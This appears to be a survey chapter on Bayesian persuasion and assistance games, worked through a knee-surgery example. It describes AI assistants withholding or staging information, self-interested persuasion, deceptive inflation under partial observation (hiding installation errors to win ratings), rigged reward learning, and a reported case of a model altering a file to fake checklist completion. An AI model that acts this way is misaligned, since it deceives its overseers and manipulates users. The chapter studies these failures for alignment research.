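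*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who first runs a public test and may then run hidden ones, choosing which of their results to disclose. In one example, the sender gets 0, 2 or 3 depending on the receiver's action, and the receiver takes the middle action, worth 2, when she puts the probability of the good state between one third and two thirds. If the public test leaves her at one third, the sender would like to run a hidden test that reveals the state and disclose the result only if it is good. The receiver knows this, so when she sees no good result, her probability falls below one third and she no longer takes the middle action. If she is unsure enough how many hidden tests were possible, the sender can't earn what it would have earned under full commitment.

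This limit doesn't apply to the knee example. At a belief of 0.6 she already does what the assistant wants, and at 0 she is certain, so the assistant gains nothing from another hidden test at either belief. Suspicion of further hidden tests protects people only when the assistant could still gain from running one.

### When the assistant doesn't know her preferences

Kamenica and Gentzkow's sender knows the receiver's payoffs, whereas the assistant in an assistance game does not initially know θ. Gradwohl, Hu and Smorodinsky (2026), in *Robustness of Persuasion to Receiver Preferences*, show that a tiny amount of uncertainty about the receiver's payoffs is harmless to the sender for almost all payoffs. The exceptions come from ties. In one, a recruiter is almost indifferent between offering a qualified candidate a short contract and a long one. If the recruiter is exactly indifferent and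 breaks the tie in the candidate's favor, the candidate's expected payoff is 0.5, but if the recruiter even slightly prefers the short contract, it is less than 0.1.

The assistant's uncertainty about a person's preferences needn't be small in an assistance game, and Kamenica and Gentzkow's method handles larger uncertainty by averaging the sender's payoff over the receiver's possible preferences. Suppose the assistant thinks surgery is equally likely to be worth 6 or 8 to her. If it is worth 8, she will exercise only if she thinks the probability that her knee can heal is at least 0.8. A test whose favourable result raises her belief to 0.6 persuades her only if surgery is worth 6, so she exercises with probability 5/12. A stricter test, which comes out favourable for only a quarter of the knees that can't heal, raises her belief to 0.8 when favourable. That is enough whether surgery is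 worth 6 or 8, so she exercises with probability 5/8, and the assistant therefore uses this test. If surgery is in fact worth 6 to her, her expected payoff is now 5/8 × 8 + 3/8 × 6 = 7.25.

Because the assistant doesn't know how much she values surgery, she gets most of the benefit of full information. If it learned that surgery was worth 6 to her, it would return to the weaker test and her payoff would fall back to 6. In the standard game, she can safely teach the assistant θ only because they share a payoff. A self-interested assistant can use the same knowledge to work out how little evidence it needs to persuade her.

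### How much a misaligned sender leaves her

Yachbes and Tardos (2026), in *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees*, give an upper bound on what a person can gain from a self-interested AI. In their model, the AI sees the answers to n yes-or-no questions. The person guesses each answer and gets a point for each correct guess, while the AI gets a point for each guess of "yes". With a single question, the model is the same as the prosecutor and judge example.

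If R₀ is her expected score from her prior alone, her score when the AI chooses its best signal is at most (n + R₀)/2, so the AI closes no more than half the gap between R₀ and a perfect score of n. Since she can always score at least n/2 from her prior, her score can't rise more than 50% above R₀.

The proof starts from the fact that the two players compete for points. On any question, her point and the AI's point add up to at most 2 if the answer is yes and at most 1 if it is no, so the more points the AI can guarantee itself, the lower the limit on hers. The AI can always score well by drawing a decoy set of answers at random from the prior and reporting it together with the real set, without saying which is which. She then guesses "yes" on every question where either set has a "yes", because the chance that the answer is yes is at least one half. The AI's best signal must earn it at least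 as much as this one, which gives the bound.

If the questions are independent, she gains nothing, because the AI can treat each one as a separate prosecutor's case. If they are related, it is harder for the AI to mislead her about one without informing her about another. In an example with six questions, her score is multiplied by at most 39/31, a rise of about 26 per cent, but she isn't guaranteed any gain. These limits apply only when she scores the questions one by one, with the same reward for each correct guess.

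Competition between assistants may do more for her. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina et al., 2025) models a user who consults several AI systems, each misaligned differently. If her utility function is close to a weighted average of theirs, competition among them can serve her about as well as one aligned system would. Suppose one assistant's payoff is hers plus a bonus if she chooses exercise, and another's is hers plus an equal bonus if she chooses surgery. The average of the two is her own payoff plus a constant, so the condition holds. It fails if each assistant's payoff depends only on which treatment she picks, because then no average of their payoffs depends on whether her knee heals. In simulations with films and ethical judgements, slightly varying a language model's prompt soon produced a set of utility functions whose weighted average came close to a given target,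 though none was well aligned by itself.

### Listeners who misjudge evidence

People often give an algorithm's advice less weight than it deserves. Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, model a receiver who moves only a fraction α of the way from her prior to the belief that Bayes' rule recommends. To bring her to a threshold q, the sender needs evidence that would take a Bayesian to

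μ₀ + (q − μ₀)/α.

In the knee example this is 0.5 + 0.1/α. If she gives evidence half its weight, the assistant needs a test whose favourable result means a true chance of 0.7, and her expected payoff rises to 6.71. If she gives it a fifth of its weight, only a conclusive test will persuade her, and she gets the full 8. Below a fifth, no test can persuade her, and her payoff returns to 6.

Her beliefs are no longer calibrated in these cases, since she thinks the chance is 0.6 when it is 0.7 or even 1. Yet she does better than the calibrated listener did, because the assistant has to offer better evidence to convince her.

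Pan and colleagues prove that persuasion never leaves such a listener worse off on average than no persuasion. She may do better or worse with a sender who knows her bias than with one who takes her for a Bayesian. In their example, a listener who gives evidence a fifth of its weight gets 1/3 from the sender who knows her bias and 0 from the one who doesn't, while a listener who gives it a third of its weight gets 0.25 from the sender who knows and 0.3 from the one who doesn't. They also show how a sender can discover the bias from her choices alone. It begins with stronger evidence than she needs, because too much evidence reduces its payoff only a little while too little fails to persuade her at all. It then weakens the evidence in small steps until she stops complying. Over T meetings, its total loss from not knowing her bias grows very slowly, in proportion to log log T.

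Their guarantee doesn't extend to people who overreact. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (Kobayashi, 2025) describes a rule that raises the strength of new evidence to a power β, where a β above 1 means overreaction. With β = 2, she responds to each piece of evidence as if she had received it twice. The assistant can use a test that comes out favourable for 82 per cent of the knees that can't heal. A favourable result means a true chance of 0.55, but she takes it to mean 0.6 and asks for exercise, which is worth only 5.5.

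| How she treats evidence | True chance after a favourable result | How often she gets one | Her expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows Bayes' rule | 0.60 | 83% | 6.00 |
| Gives it half its weight | 0.70 | 71% | 6.71 |
| Gives it a fifth of its weight | 1.00 | 50% | 8.00 |
| Counts it twice | 0.55 | 91% | 5.55 |

Kamenica and Gentzkow suggested that if persuasion systematically harms people in practice, limited rationality may be the reason. The last row is an example. Her terminal preferences are unchanged and the result is genuine, but she still loses 0.45 compared with hearing nothing.

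Repetition also matters once a listener departs from Bayes' rule. For a Bayesian, any series of messages is equivalent to a single one, but *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) shows that spreading out or repeating information can move other listeners further. Suppose a listener moves only a tenth of the way to the Bayesian posterior each time she hears a result, and treats each repeat as new evidence. A conclusive favourable result raises her belief from 0.5 to 0.55, then to 0.595, and passes 0.6 only on the third hearing. The repetition helps her here because the result is conclusive, but an assistant that talks to her every day could repeat a weak result just as easily.

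### Framing

The model also assumes that both players start from the same prior. In *Information Design with Large Language Models*, Dütting, Hossain and colleagues (2025) let the sender first choose a framing, such as a slogan or a style of argument, that shifts the receiver's prior. The framing is the same in every state of the world, so it provides no evidence about the state. The receiver then updates correctly on the message that follows.

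A tiny shift in a person's prior can change her decision. Suppose a prosecutor recommends conviction for every guilty defendant and for half of the innocent ones, and the true chance of guilt is 0.33. A judge who starts from 0.33 moves to 0.496 on hearing the recommendation and acquits every time. If the prosecutor's way of speaking raises her starting belief to one third, the same recommendation takes her to 0.5, and she convicts about two thirds of defendants. In the knee example, a slogan that raised the person's prior from 0.5 to 0.6 would make any test unnecessary, because she would ask for exercise at once and get 5.

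Dütting and colleagues used language models to search for framings. In their case study, an invented outdoor clothing brand wants to attract fashion-conscious customers. One model writes a slogan and product description, another estimates what customers would then believe about the clothes, and a third scores the text for accuracy. A solver then works out the best pattern of discounts for those beliefs, and the first model uses the result to revise its text. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 both improved on their starting text, which the real brand Patagonia uses, though it was written for other customers.

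To check the estimates, the researchers asked 55 people to compare product types two at a time after reading the Patagonia text. GPT-5.2's estimate of their beliefs was very close to the group average, and Claude Sonnet 4 ranked the product types in the same order as the group. This check covered only one text and only group averages. The improved texts' scores depend on a model's estimate of what customers would believe, so the study doesn't show that the texts would persuade real customers.

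Treating framing as a change in beliefs is partly a modelling choice. Dütting and colleagues cite experiments in which people played the same game differently when it was called the "Community Game" rather than the "Stock Market Game". The results are consistent with the name changing what players believed and not what they wanted. A slogan that made someone care more about exercise itself would change their preferences, like the praise in the first section. Kamenica and Gentzkow's model rules out such changes by keeping the receiver's payoffs fixed. *Bayesian Risk Preference Persuasion* (Liu, 2026) drops that assumption and lets information change the receiver's attitude to risk.

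## When an assistant with the same goals withholds information

An assistant that shares a person's payoff does best to tell her everything, provided that telling her doesn't itself reduce the payoff and she reasons by Bayes' rule. Often it can't tell her everything, and she may misjudge what it does tell her. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) identifies three reasons why an assistant with exactly her goals might gain by keeping information from her.

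### Less informative observations

In a partially observable assistance game, each player may see only part of the state of the world. The game keeps the states, actions, rewards and hidden θ of the standard game, and adds a set of possible observations for each player and a rule O(o_H, o_A | s′, a_H, a_A), which gives the probability of each pair of observations, given the new state and both players' last actions. Each player acts on the history of its own observations and actions. The assistant can therefore affect what the person sees, but it can't alter her terminal preferences, because θ is still static.

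One observation is at most as informative as another if someone who had the second could produce the first from it without knowing the state. Formally, if P and P̂ give the probabilities of what she sees in each state s, then P̂ is at most as informative as P if there is a function F, possibly random, such that for every s

if X follows P(· | s), then F(X) follows P̂(· | s).

A knee test reported as a score is at least as informative as the same test reported as "good" or "bad", because anyone with the score can work out the verdict. An assistant's action interferes with a person's observations if another action would have the same effects on the world and on immediate rewards but give her a strictly more informative observation, whatever she does. The requirement of equal effects excludes cases where the assistant could inform her only by changing the world or the immediate rewards.

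An assistant that shares a person's goals often does best by being open with her. In one of Emmons and colleagues' examples, the assistant installs CUDA, a toolkit for running programs on graphics processors, on a machine that keeps no log. The installation works half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which has a payoff of 1 if the installation worked and −2 if it failed. Without a log, running the experiment has an average payoff of −0.5, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. If the assistant switches logging on first, she runs the experiment only after a success and gets 0.5 on average, so the best policy is to keep a log even though it shows her the assistant's failures.

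Emmons and colleagues prove that an assistant never needs to interfere with a person's observations if it has no private information, meaning that she could work out everything it observes from what she observes. If she gets a more informative observation, she can ignore the extra detail and still do whatever she would have done with a less informative one.

### Hiding what would mislead her

Suppose she now looks up which of ten versions of CUDA are available. The assistant knows which versions work with her other software, but it can tell her only by removing versions from the list. She earns 1 for installing an available version that works and 0 otherwise. If three versions are available and only one works, she picks it from the full list a third of the time, but always picks it if the assistant removes the other two. The assistant interferes in every optimal pair of policies, and she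 only has to install a version on the list.

The knee example can work the same way. Suppose a scan shows for certain whether her knee can heal, but only the assistant can read it. The assistant can only pass on or withhold the result of the 70/30 test from the first section. It withholds good results when the scan shows that the knee can't heal. Of 100 people like her, 35 have a knee that can heal and get a good result, so they ask for exercise, worth 10. The other 65 get a bad result or none and have surgery, worth 6. The average is 7.4, compared with 6.5 if the assistant passed on every result.

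Each time the assistant withholds a result, she learns less than she could have. But if she knows the assistant's policy, she learns more from it overall than she would from full disclosure. A missing result then means the test was good and the scan was bad, and a good result means her knee can certainly heal. Emmons and colleagues therefore define interference for whole policies as well as for single actions, and prove that every game has an optimal pair of policies with no policy-level interference. The proof replaces any interfering policy with a more informative one and lets her blur the extra information herself.

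In the knee example, the assistant in such a pair passes on results only when the scan is good. She then chooses exercise if she receives results and surgery if she doesn't, which earns her 8, the most she could get with full information.

The definition of interference for whole policies has some odd consequences. For example, an assistant that knows a door is locked and doesn't try the handle counts as interfering, because the person would have learned this by watching it try and fail.

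If the assistant can send her any message without using up time or other resources, some optimal pair of policies has no interference, even at the level of single actions. In the knee example, the assistant would tell her what the scan shows. Emmons and colleagues doubt that this would prevent interference in practice, because messages take time to read and people may misunderstand them.

### What she must know about the assistant

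The table shows her average payoff in the knee example under three assistant policies. If she takes results at face value, she doesn't change her beliefs when a result is missing.

| The assistant's policy | She takes results at face value | She knows the policy | She expects results only after a good scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes on every result | 6.5 | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| Withholds good results after a bad scan | 7.4 | 7.4 | 5.9 |
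| Passes on results only after a good scan | 7.4 | 8.0 | 8.0 |

If she expects the last policy but the assistant passes on everything, she exercises every time and gets 5, one point less than if she had surgery without consulting it. She does worse because she misreads the assistant.

Emmons and colleagues prove that a person who knows the game and the assistant's policy can form calibrated beliefs about the world even when the assistant interferes. She can treat the assistant as a known part of her environment and apply Bayes' rule. Interference then leaves her less certain but not mistaken, so Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception". If the assistant changes its policy between games, she also needs to know its starting policy and how it updates. If she doesn't know the policy, calibrated probabilities for the possible policies are enough.

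Without that knowledge, she can choose well and still be wrong about the facts. If the assistant withholds good results after a bad scan and she takes results at face value, she thinks her chance of healing is 0.7 when it is actually 1, and 0.5 when it is actually 0. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future assistants could tell users when they withhold something and let users override that choice.

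Even knowing the policy isn't enough if her memory is poor. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models a person who reasons correctly from a corrupted memory of what she has seen, like someone who looks for her phone in the wrong places because she misremembers where she last saw it. In the paper's simulations, an assistant can infer from her actions how quickly she forgets, then choose between telling her what to do and giving her a hint about what she saw.

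Playing optimally is also hard for her. Lazarski and Fisac point out that her best action in an assistance game depends on what the robot currently believes about her goal, so she has to track its beliefs as well as the world. No efficient method can find an optimal pair of policies for every partially observable game. The problem probably becomes easier if both players share everything they know, which is another argument for open communication.

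### When more information helps both players

Information can't hurt a person who decides alone and uses it well. For two players with common interests, *Signaling and mediation in games with common interests* (Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya, 2010) shows when one arrangement of private signals is better than another. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) applies this result to a game in which an assistant can act, switch itself off or leave the decision to the person. In this game, making either player better informed never lowers the payoff of the best pair of policies.

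But it may be best for the assistant not to consult her. In one of Garber and colleagues' examples, an assistant has code for deleting some files. It knows whether the code suits the old or the new version of her operating system, and only she knows which version she has. The code is equally likely to suit either version, and she is equally likely to have either. Not running the code earns 0, and running it earns these payoffs:

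| Her system | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks her, it earns an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1, because she approves only if she has the new system. It does better to run old code without asking and to ask only about new code, which earns an average of (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. She can then also infer from being asked that the code is new.

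Garber and colleagues also study a person who infers nothing from the assistant's decision to ask. Giving her better information can lower the payoff, though giving the assistant better information still can't. An assistant that shares her goals might therefore prefer to leave her less informed.

### Staging a choice to learn a preference

An assistant may also interfere to learn θ. In Emmons and colleagues' example, a person chooses between two machines on a computing cluster. Some machines specialise in graphics processors (GPUs) and others in ordinary processors (CPUs), made by Intel or AMD. She cares a lot about GPU versus CPU and a little about Intel versus AMD, and the assistant knows neither preference. She chooses first and gets 1 if she likes the machine. Later the assistant chooses a GPU or CPU machine for her, and a good choice is worth 10.

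Suppose both machines on offer are CPU machines, one Intel and one AMD, and each of her possible preferences is equally likely. If she sees this, she picks her favourite and gets 1. The assistant doesn't learn whether she prefers CPUs or GPUs, so its later guess is right half the time and gets her 5 on average, for a total of 6. Now suppose the assistant makes one of the machines look like a GPU machine. It learns from her choice which kind she prefers and later gets 10 for her. She picks blindly between Intel and AMD, which is worth 0.5 on average, so the total is 10.5.

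She could also reach 10.5 without interference by using her choice as a code, for example taking the first machine if she prefers GPUs and the second if she prefers CPUs. If she played optimally, she would do this, and the assistant would have no reason to interfere. But nobody would choose that way without agreeing on the code first. Emmons and colleagues show that if she picks what she likes best, an optimal pair of policies in this game has to include interference.

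The assistant has no reason to interfere if it and the person can talk freely. She picks her favourite, says that she prefers GPUs, and gets a payoff of 11. Emmons and colleagues reply that asking becomes a burden when the assistant has many decisions to make. That is a fair point about a long working relationship, but their example has only one such decision, so asking her one question would work better than the trick. The trick is also worse than withholding information, because the assistant shows her something false.

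### Making a choice easier

The last reason applies even if neither player knows anything the other doesn't. Emmons and colleagues use a common model of human error, Boltzmann rationality. The person picks each option with probability proportional to exp(β × its expected payoff), where β measures how reliably she picks the better one. She is more likely to choose wrongly when the options have nearly equal expected payoffs.

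Suppose she must run a command with one of two settings. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The assistant can show her the full manual, which says which setting is right and how much it is worth, or a summary that says only which is right. With the summary, she chooses between an expected 4 and 0. With the manual, she chooses between 7 and 0 half the time and between 1 and 0 the other half. At β = 1, she gets the choice between 1 and 0 wrong 27 per cent of the time and the choice between 4 and 0 wrong 2 per cent of the time.

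| | β = 0.1 | β = 1 | β = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full manual | 2.60 | 3.86 | 3.98 |
| Summary | 2.39 | 3.93 | 4.00 |

The summary is better at β = 1, though by less than 2 per cent. The manual is better for someone who chooses almost at random. When the stakes are high, a gap of 7 improves her odds much more than a gap of 4. Emmons and colleagues prove that both patterns are general. Extra information can't hurt her when β is small enough. When β is large enough, it hurts her if it changes only how much better the best option is, not which option is best.

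This result depends heavily on the error model. Emmons and colleagues motivate it by saying that a long manual is easier to misread, but their calculation doesn't include the manual's length. In the model, the human makes mistakes only because she cares less when less is at stake, and those mistakes reduce her payoff only slightly. Emmons and colleagues haven't tested the prediction on people.

### A simulated trade-off

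Hiding things can also destroy information that only the person has. To measure this, Emmons and colleagues simulated a shop with five products. Each product is worth the sum of two qualities, both random numbers between 0 and 1. The shopper can see the first quality of each product, and the assistant can see the second quality of some of them. The assistant hides a fixed number of products, and the shopper then chooses among the rest by the first quality. The assistant does best by hiding the products with the lowest second quality, treating any second quality it hasn't seen as 0.5.

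The simulations used 30,000 trials per setting and values of β from 0.01 to 100. When the assistant knew two second qualities and β was 0.01, it did best by hiding four products, effectively choosing for her. As β rose and she chose more reliably, hiding many products lowered the reward more. When the assistant knew no second qualities, each extra hidden product lowered the reward. The more it knew, the more it gained by hiding products.

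The two extremes, a person who chooses at random and one who always picks the best product she can see, have exact answers. With two second qualities known to the assistant, the average payoffs are:

| Products hidden | She picks at random | She picks the best she can see |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

For the reliable person, hiding one product gains only 0.02. If the assistant instead told her the two qualities it knows, she would get about 1.40.

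### Rewarding what an evaluator believes

In all these cases the assistant gains only if the person actually does better. But developers usually train language models on people's ratings of their behaviour, and a rating depends on what the evaluator believes happened. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses what follows when the evaluator sees only part of what the assistant did.

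Let G(s) be the true value of a course of events s, and let O(s) be what the evaluator sees of it. She has a belief B(s′ | O(s)) about what happened, and she compares results by their average value under that belief:

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) · G(s′), summed over the possible courses of events s′.

Lang and colleagues prove that if a given course of events always produces the same observations for the human, standard training with unlimited comparisons favours the policy with the highest average G_obs, regardless of its average G.

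In the main example, an assistant installs a driver, worth 1, and may then try to install CUDA. Success raises the total to 11 and failure lowers it to −4. The assistant can also suppress error messages during the installation. Suppose a hidden failure lowers the total to −5, because the evaluator dislikes concealment. If the log mentions only the driver, the assistant either stopped there or hid a failure. If the evaluator puts the chance of a hidden failure at 0.2, she values this log at 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−5) = −0.2.

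If the installation works half the time, installing CUDA openly is worth 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5, and she values it correctly. Suppressing errors is worth 3, but she values it at 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−0.2) = 5.4. Training therefore teaches the assistant to hide errors, unless she puts the chance of a hidden failure above five sixths. An assistant that shared her payoff would install CUDA openly whatever she believed, because 3.5 is more than 3.

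An evaluator can also lose out by being too suspicious. In another example, the assistant has installed the programming language Python, worth 1, and can add a package called NumPy, which raises the total to 6 if the installation works and lowers it to 0 if it fails. A successful installation normally leaves no trace in the log. The assistant can produce a long log to prove its success, but this lowers the evaluator's payoff by 1 because she doesn't want to read it. The table compares two evaluators when the installation works 90 per cent of the time. If the log shows no trace of the installation, one evaluator thinks it succeeded with probability 0.9 and the other puts that probability at 0.1.

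| What the assistant does | True value | Value to the trusting evaluator | Value to the suspicious evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs NumPy quietly | 5.4 | 4.95 | 1.35 |
| Installs it with a long log | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Doesn't install it | 1 | 5.5 | 1.5 |

The trusting evaluator trains an assistant that skips the work, and the suspicious one trains an assistant that gives her excessive proof, so neither gets the quiet installation, which is best. Lang and colleagues call the first failure deceptive inflation, in which the assistant gets better ratings by making her overestimate it more. They call the second overjustification, in which it gives up real value to stop her underestimating it. They prove that at least one of these failures must occur if no truly optimal policy gets the top ratings and training settles on a policy that isn't truly optimal. This is because a policy's average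 rating equals its true value plus the average overestimate minus the average underestimate. A policy with higher ratings but lower value than a truly optimal one must therefore increase the overestimate or reduce the underestimate.

More careful rating can't always solve the problem. Suppose options A and B look the same to the evaluator, A is the best available, and trying for A occasionally produces C, which looks different. If she favours the appearance A and B share, training picks B, because B produces it every time. If she favours C's appearance, training picks C.

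The gap between ratings and true value closes if the evaluator knows the assistant's exact policy and reasons by Bayes' rule. She would then know that a log without CUDA means a hidden failure, so she would value the suppressed installation at 3. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic.

### Correcting for the evaluator's beliefs

Lang and colleagues also tried giving the learning program the evaluator's beliefs, so that it could infer her values from her ratings. In four simulated cases, standard training never found the best policy, and the corrected version found it in three. It failed in the fourth because a successful installation looks the same to her whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, so her ratings don't reveal how much she values each of these outcomes separately.

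The correction requires an accurate model of her beliefs. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) argue that nobody holds a probability for every possible course of events, and instead model her beliefs as a list of features that she thinks are present. In an early experiment, a simulated robot hand held itself in front of a ball, and evaluators watching a video sometimes thought it had grasped the ball. A program that models this belief can attribute their approval to grasping the ball. Lang and Forré prove that a model of her beliefs needn't be exact, as long as it can represent everything the true one can. They suggest building one from a large AI model, but haven't tested this.

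They also collect evidence that the problem occurs outside toy examples. In one experiment, a language model altered a file so that a simulated evaluator believed the model had completed a checklist. In another, models trained on ratings led people who were short of time or expertise to overestimate the quality of the models' answers and programs. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) models the same problem in AI agents as a game between an agent and a monitor that sees only part of what the agent does.

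*RLHS* (2025) objects that Lang and colleagues count only what happens during the interaction. Someone whose assistant misleads her about her knee may rate the conversation highly but be worse off months later, when the exercise has failed. The training method in *RLHS* therefore simulates hindsight, so that feedback can reflect the results of the user's decision.

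## Assistance when the person's terminal preferences can change

The praise in the knee example changed what the person valued for its own sake. An assistant built on the standard game, where θ is fixed, treats her new wishes as evidence of what she wanted all along.

### Heroin and strawberries

The AI safety researchers Stuart Armstrong and Rohin Shah disagreed about what follows from this. Their exchange began with Armstrong's blog post *How should AIs update a prior over human preferences*, which argues that a prior over preferences is of little use by itself. Preferences can't be inferred from behaviour alone, so an assistant also needs what Armstrong calls a bridging law, an assumption that links what people do to what they want. In the standard assistance game, the bridging law is that the person knows her reward function and acts on it, perhaps with some random error.

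Consider someone who would refuse heroin if the assistant asked her, but would want more if the assistant forced it on her first. Suppose the assistant can predict both responses. If it relies on the bridging law, it needs a reward function that makes sense of both, and Armstrong offered this one:

R = I_asked · R_no heroin + I_forced · R_heroin.

I_asked is 1 if the assistant asked her first and 0 otherwise, and I_forced is 1 if it forced heroin on her first and 0 otherwise. This fixed reward depends on what the assistant has done, like the one that would lead an assistant to praise the person with the bad knee. If respecting her refusal is worth 1 and supplying her habit is worth 10, the best policy is to force heroin on her and then supply more. By its own assumptions, the assistant is giving her what she wants, and it hasn't tricked itself or made an error in its reasoning.

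She can block this by refusing before the assistant acts, because the assistant has then heard her answer. But Armstrong pointed out that a capable assistant would learn that people can come to endorse things they would have wanted to avoid. It could then exploit this wherever she hadn't yet given an answer.

Banning compound rewards of this kind wouldn't work, because many reasonable preferences have the same form. A patient may want an operation only if she has consented to it, and an assistant that maximises that reward would try to persuade her to consent. Banning every change of preference wouldn't work either, because an assistant that prevented all such changes would have to stop people from ever acquiring a taste. In another of Armstrong's cases, a person feels sick at the thought of eating strawberries and says, correctly, that she wouldn't enjoy them. The assistant knows they would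 become her favourite food after a few tries, so it talks her into trying some, and she comes to love them. Most people would accept this, but few would accept the same method used with heroin.

Armstrong concluded that people's judgements about the difference between arguing and forcing must go into the bridging law, because the reward function won't supply them. He added that for a very powerful assistant, arguing and forcing might be almost the same thing.

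### Learning without rigging

Shah replied that an optimal policy for an assistance game can't rig what it learns, relative to the game's prior. The assistant is gathering evidence about θ, which is fixed before play begins, so its possible later beliefs must average out to its current belief whatever it does, like those of the listener in Bayesian persuasion. It can choose how much to learn, but it can't plan to be convinced of something in particular.

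For example, suppose the assistant thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that a person likes heroin. It also thinks that after a dose, people who like heroin ask for more 95 per cent of the time, and people who don't like it ask 5 per cent of the time. If it gives her a dose and she asks for more, its belief rises to 16 per cent. But it expects her to ask only 5.9 per cent of the time, and its average belief across both outcomes is still 1 per cent. It therefore has no reason to give her heroin to get her to ask for more.

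The assistant is badly wrong about addiction, though. If almost everyone asks for more, its belief will rise almost every time. A second request will raise that belief to 78 per cent if the assistant counts the requests as separate evidence. Shah accepted that an assistant with a wrong model could give someone heroin to see whether she likes it, conclude that she does, and keep supplying it. He distinguished this mistake from deliberately steering the learning.

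An assistant with a correct model of addiction would expect nearly everyone to ask for more after a forced dose, so the request would leave its belief at 1 per cent. It can reason like this only if its bridging law allows the drug to cause a request. If every request must express θ, only the compound reward remains.

Shah traced rigging to designs in which one part of a system estimates preferences by a fixed rule and a more capable part chooses actions to best satisfy the estimated preferences. The more capable part can learn which actions make the rule produce an easy goal. Shah proposed training a single system to maximise expected reward under the prior, so that the part choosing actions can't use information that the estimating part lacks.

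Armstrong said he had misunderstood Shah's point, and agreed that there is no rigging if the prior and the updates concern things that are truly beyond the assistant's influence. Shah said he wasn't claiming that writing down an assistance game guarantees safety. A bad prior or update rule would still cause problems, and if a person really went from not wanting heroin to wanting it within one game, the policy would no longer be optimal and nobody could be sure what it would do. He also agreed that assistance games come nowhere near solving the strawberry problem.

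The remaining disagreement was practical. Armstrong thinks many procedures that look like updating a prior can be rigged. His example is an assistant that starts undecided between giving people cake and giving them death, then does whatever its programmer says. If death is easier to provide, the assistant gains by getting the programmer to say "death".

### Testing whether an assistant can steer its learning

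Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, formalized this disagreement as two conditions. They study an assistant that learns its reward function while acting on it. A learning process ρ assigns a probability P(R | h, ρ) to each reward function R, given the complete history h of the assistant's actions and observations.

The process is uninfluenceable if the reward function depends only on the environment μ, meaning the facts that determine how the world responds to the assistant. Formally, there must be a rule η, which gives the probability of each reward function in each environment, such that

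P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h), summed over the possible environments μ.

The assistant's actions can then reveal which environment it is in, but they can't change the reward function that goes with it. A weaker condition is that the process is unriggable, meaning that the average reward function the assistant expects to end up with is the same whatever policy it follows.

In one example, a child asks one parent for career advice and treats the answer as final. If the answer is "banker", the child gets a reward of 10 for becoming a banker. If it is "doctor", the child gets a reward of 1 for becoming a doctor. Whether the child can steer the result depends on what the parents would say.

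| What the child expects | What choosing a parent does | The process is |
|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, and either career is equally likely | reveals a settled fact | uninfluenceable |
| Each parent is equally likely to name either career, independently | can decide the career, but without favouring either on average | unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | decides the career | riggable |

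The standard assistance game belongs in the first row. The last row includes an assistant that takes requests at face value and knows that praise will change the person's request from "surgery" to "exercise".

An assistant with a riggable process may choose an action that loses reward under every reward function. Suppose asking the mother costs the child 1, whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because that yields 10 − 1 = 9, while asking the father yields 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an unriggable process never leads to this kind of choice, and that the reward functions of any riggable process can be relabelled so that it does.

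The researchers also trained simple agents on a grid, with money one step north, a stethoscope one step south, the father one step west and the mother two steps east. The money is worth 10 to a banker, the stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and each step subtracts 0.1. If the agent asks nobody, it values the two careers equally. The table compares this agent with one whose goal is whatever the mother would say, which they treated as the correct answer.

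| What the parents will say | What the ordinary agent does | Value by its own estimate | True value | Value for the other agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
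| Both the same, either equally likely | asks the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the second row, the agent can predict the answer but avoids hearing it, because hearing it would commit the agent to the less rewarding career. An assistant that expects a person to forbid something profitable would have the same reason not to ask her.

Unriggable processes can also go wrong. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent plays chess as white or black, and the agent gets a reward for winning. Before the toss, the agent can reverse the reward so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. The reward is still equally likely to be for a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent reverses the reward.

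Armstrong and colleagues use a counterfactual to make any learning process uninfluenceable. If someone tells an assistant to maximise the reward that will be written in an envelope in an hour, the assistant can write the reward itself. If the instruction is instead to maximise what would have been written had nobody switched the assistant on, writing in the envelope gains it nothing. In the knee example, the person would have asked for surgery if nobody had switched the assistant on, so praising her would gain the assistant nothing. But a good test result wouldn't change the assistant's goal either. To use the test result, the assistant would have to learn how she would have valued the possible outcomes, not just which treatment she would have requested.

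Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions require designers to decide a lot in advance, since a process that people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning*, Armstrong's informal summary of the paper, raised a more basic objection. Suppose the reward is the amount a person smiles, and the assistant can't affect the choice of that reward. This process meets the conditions, but the assistant still has a strong incentive to inject her with a drug that makes her smile. Because the conditions protect only the choice of goal, they don't protect the person if the goal depends on her state of mind.

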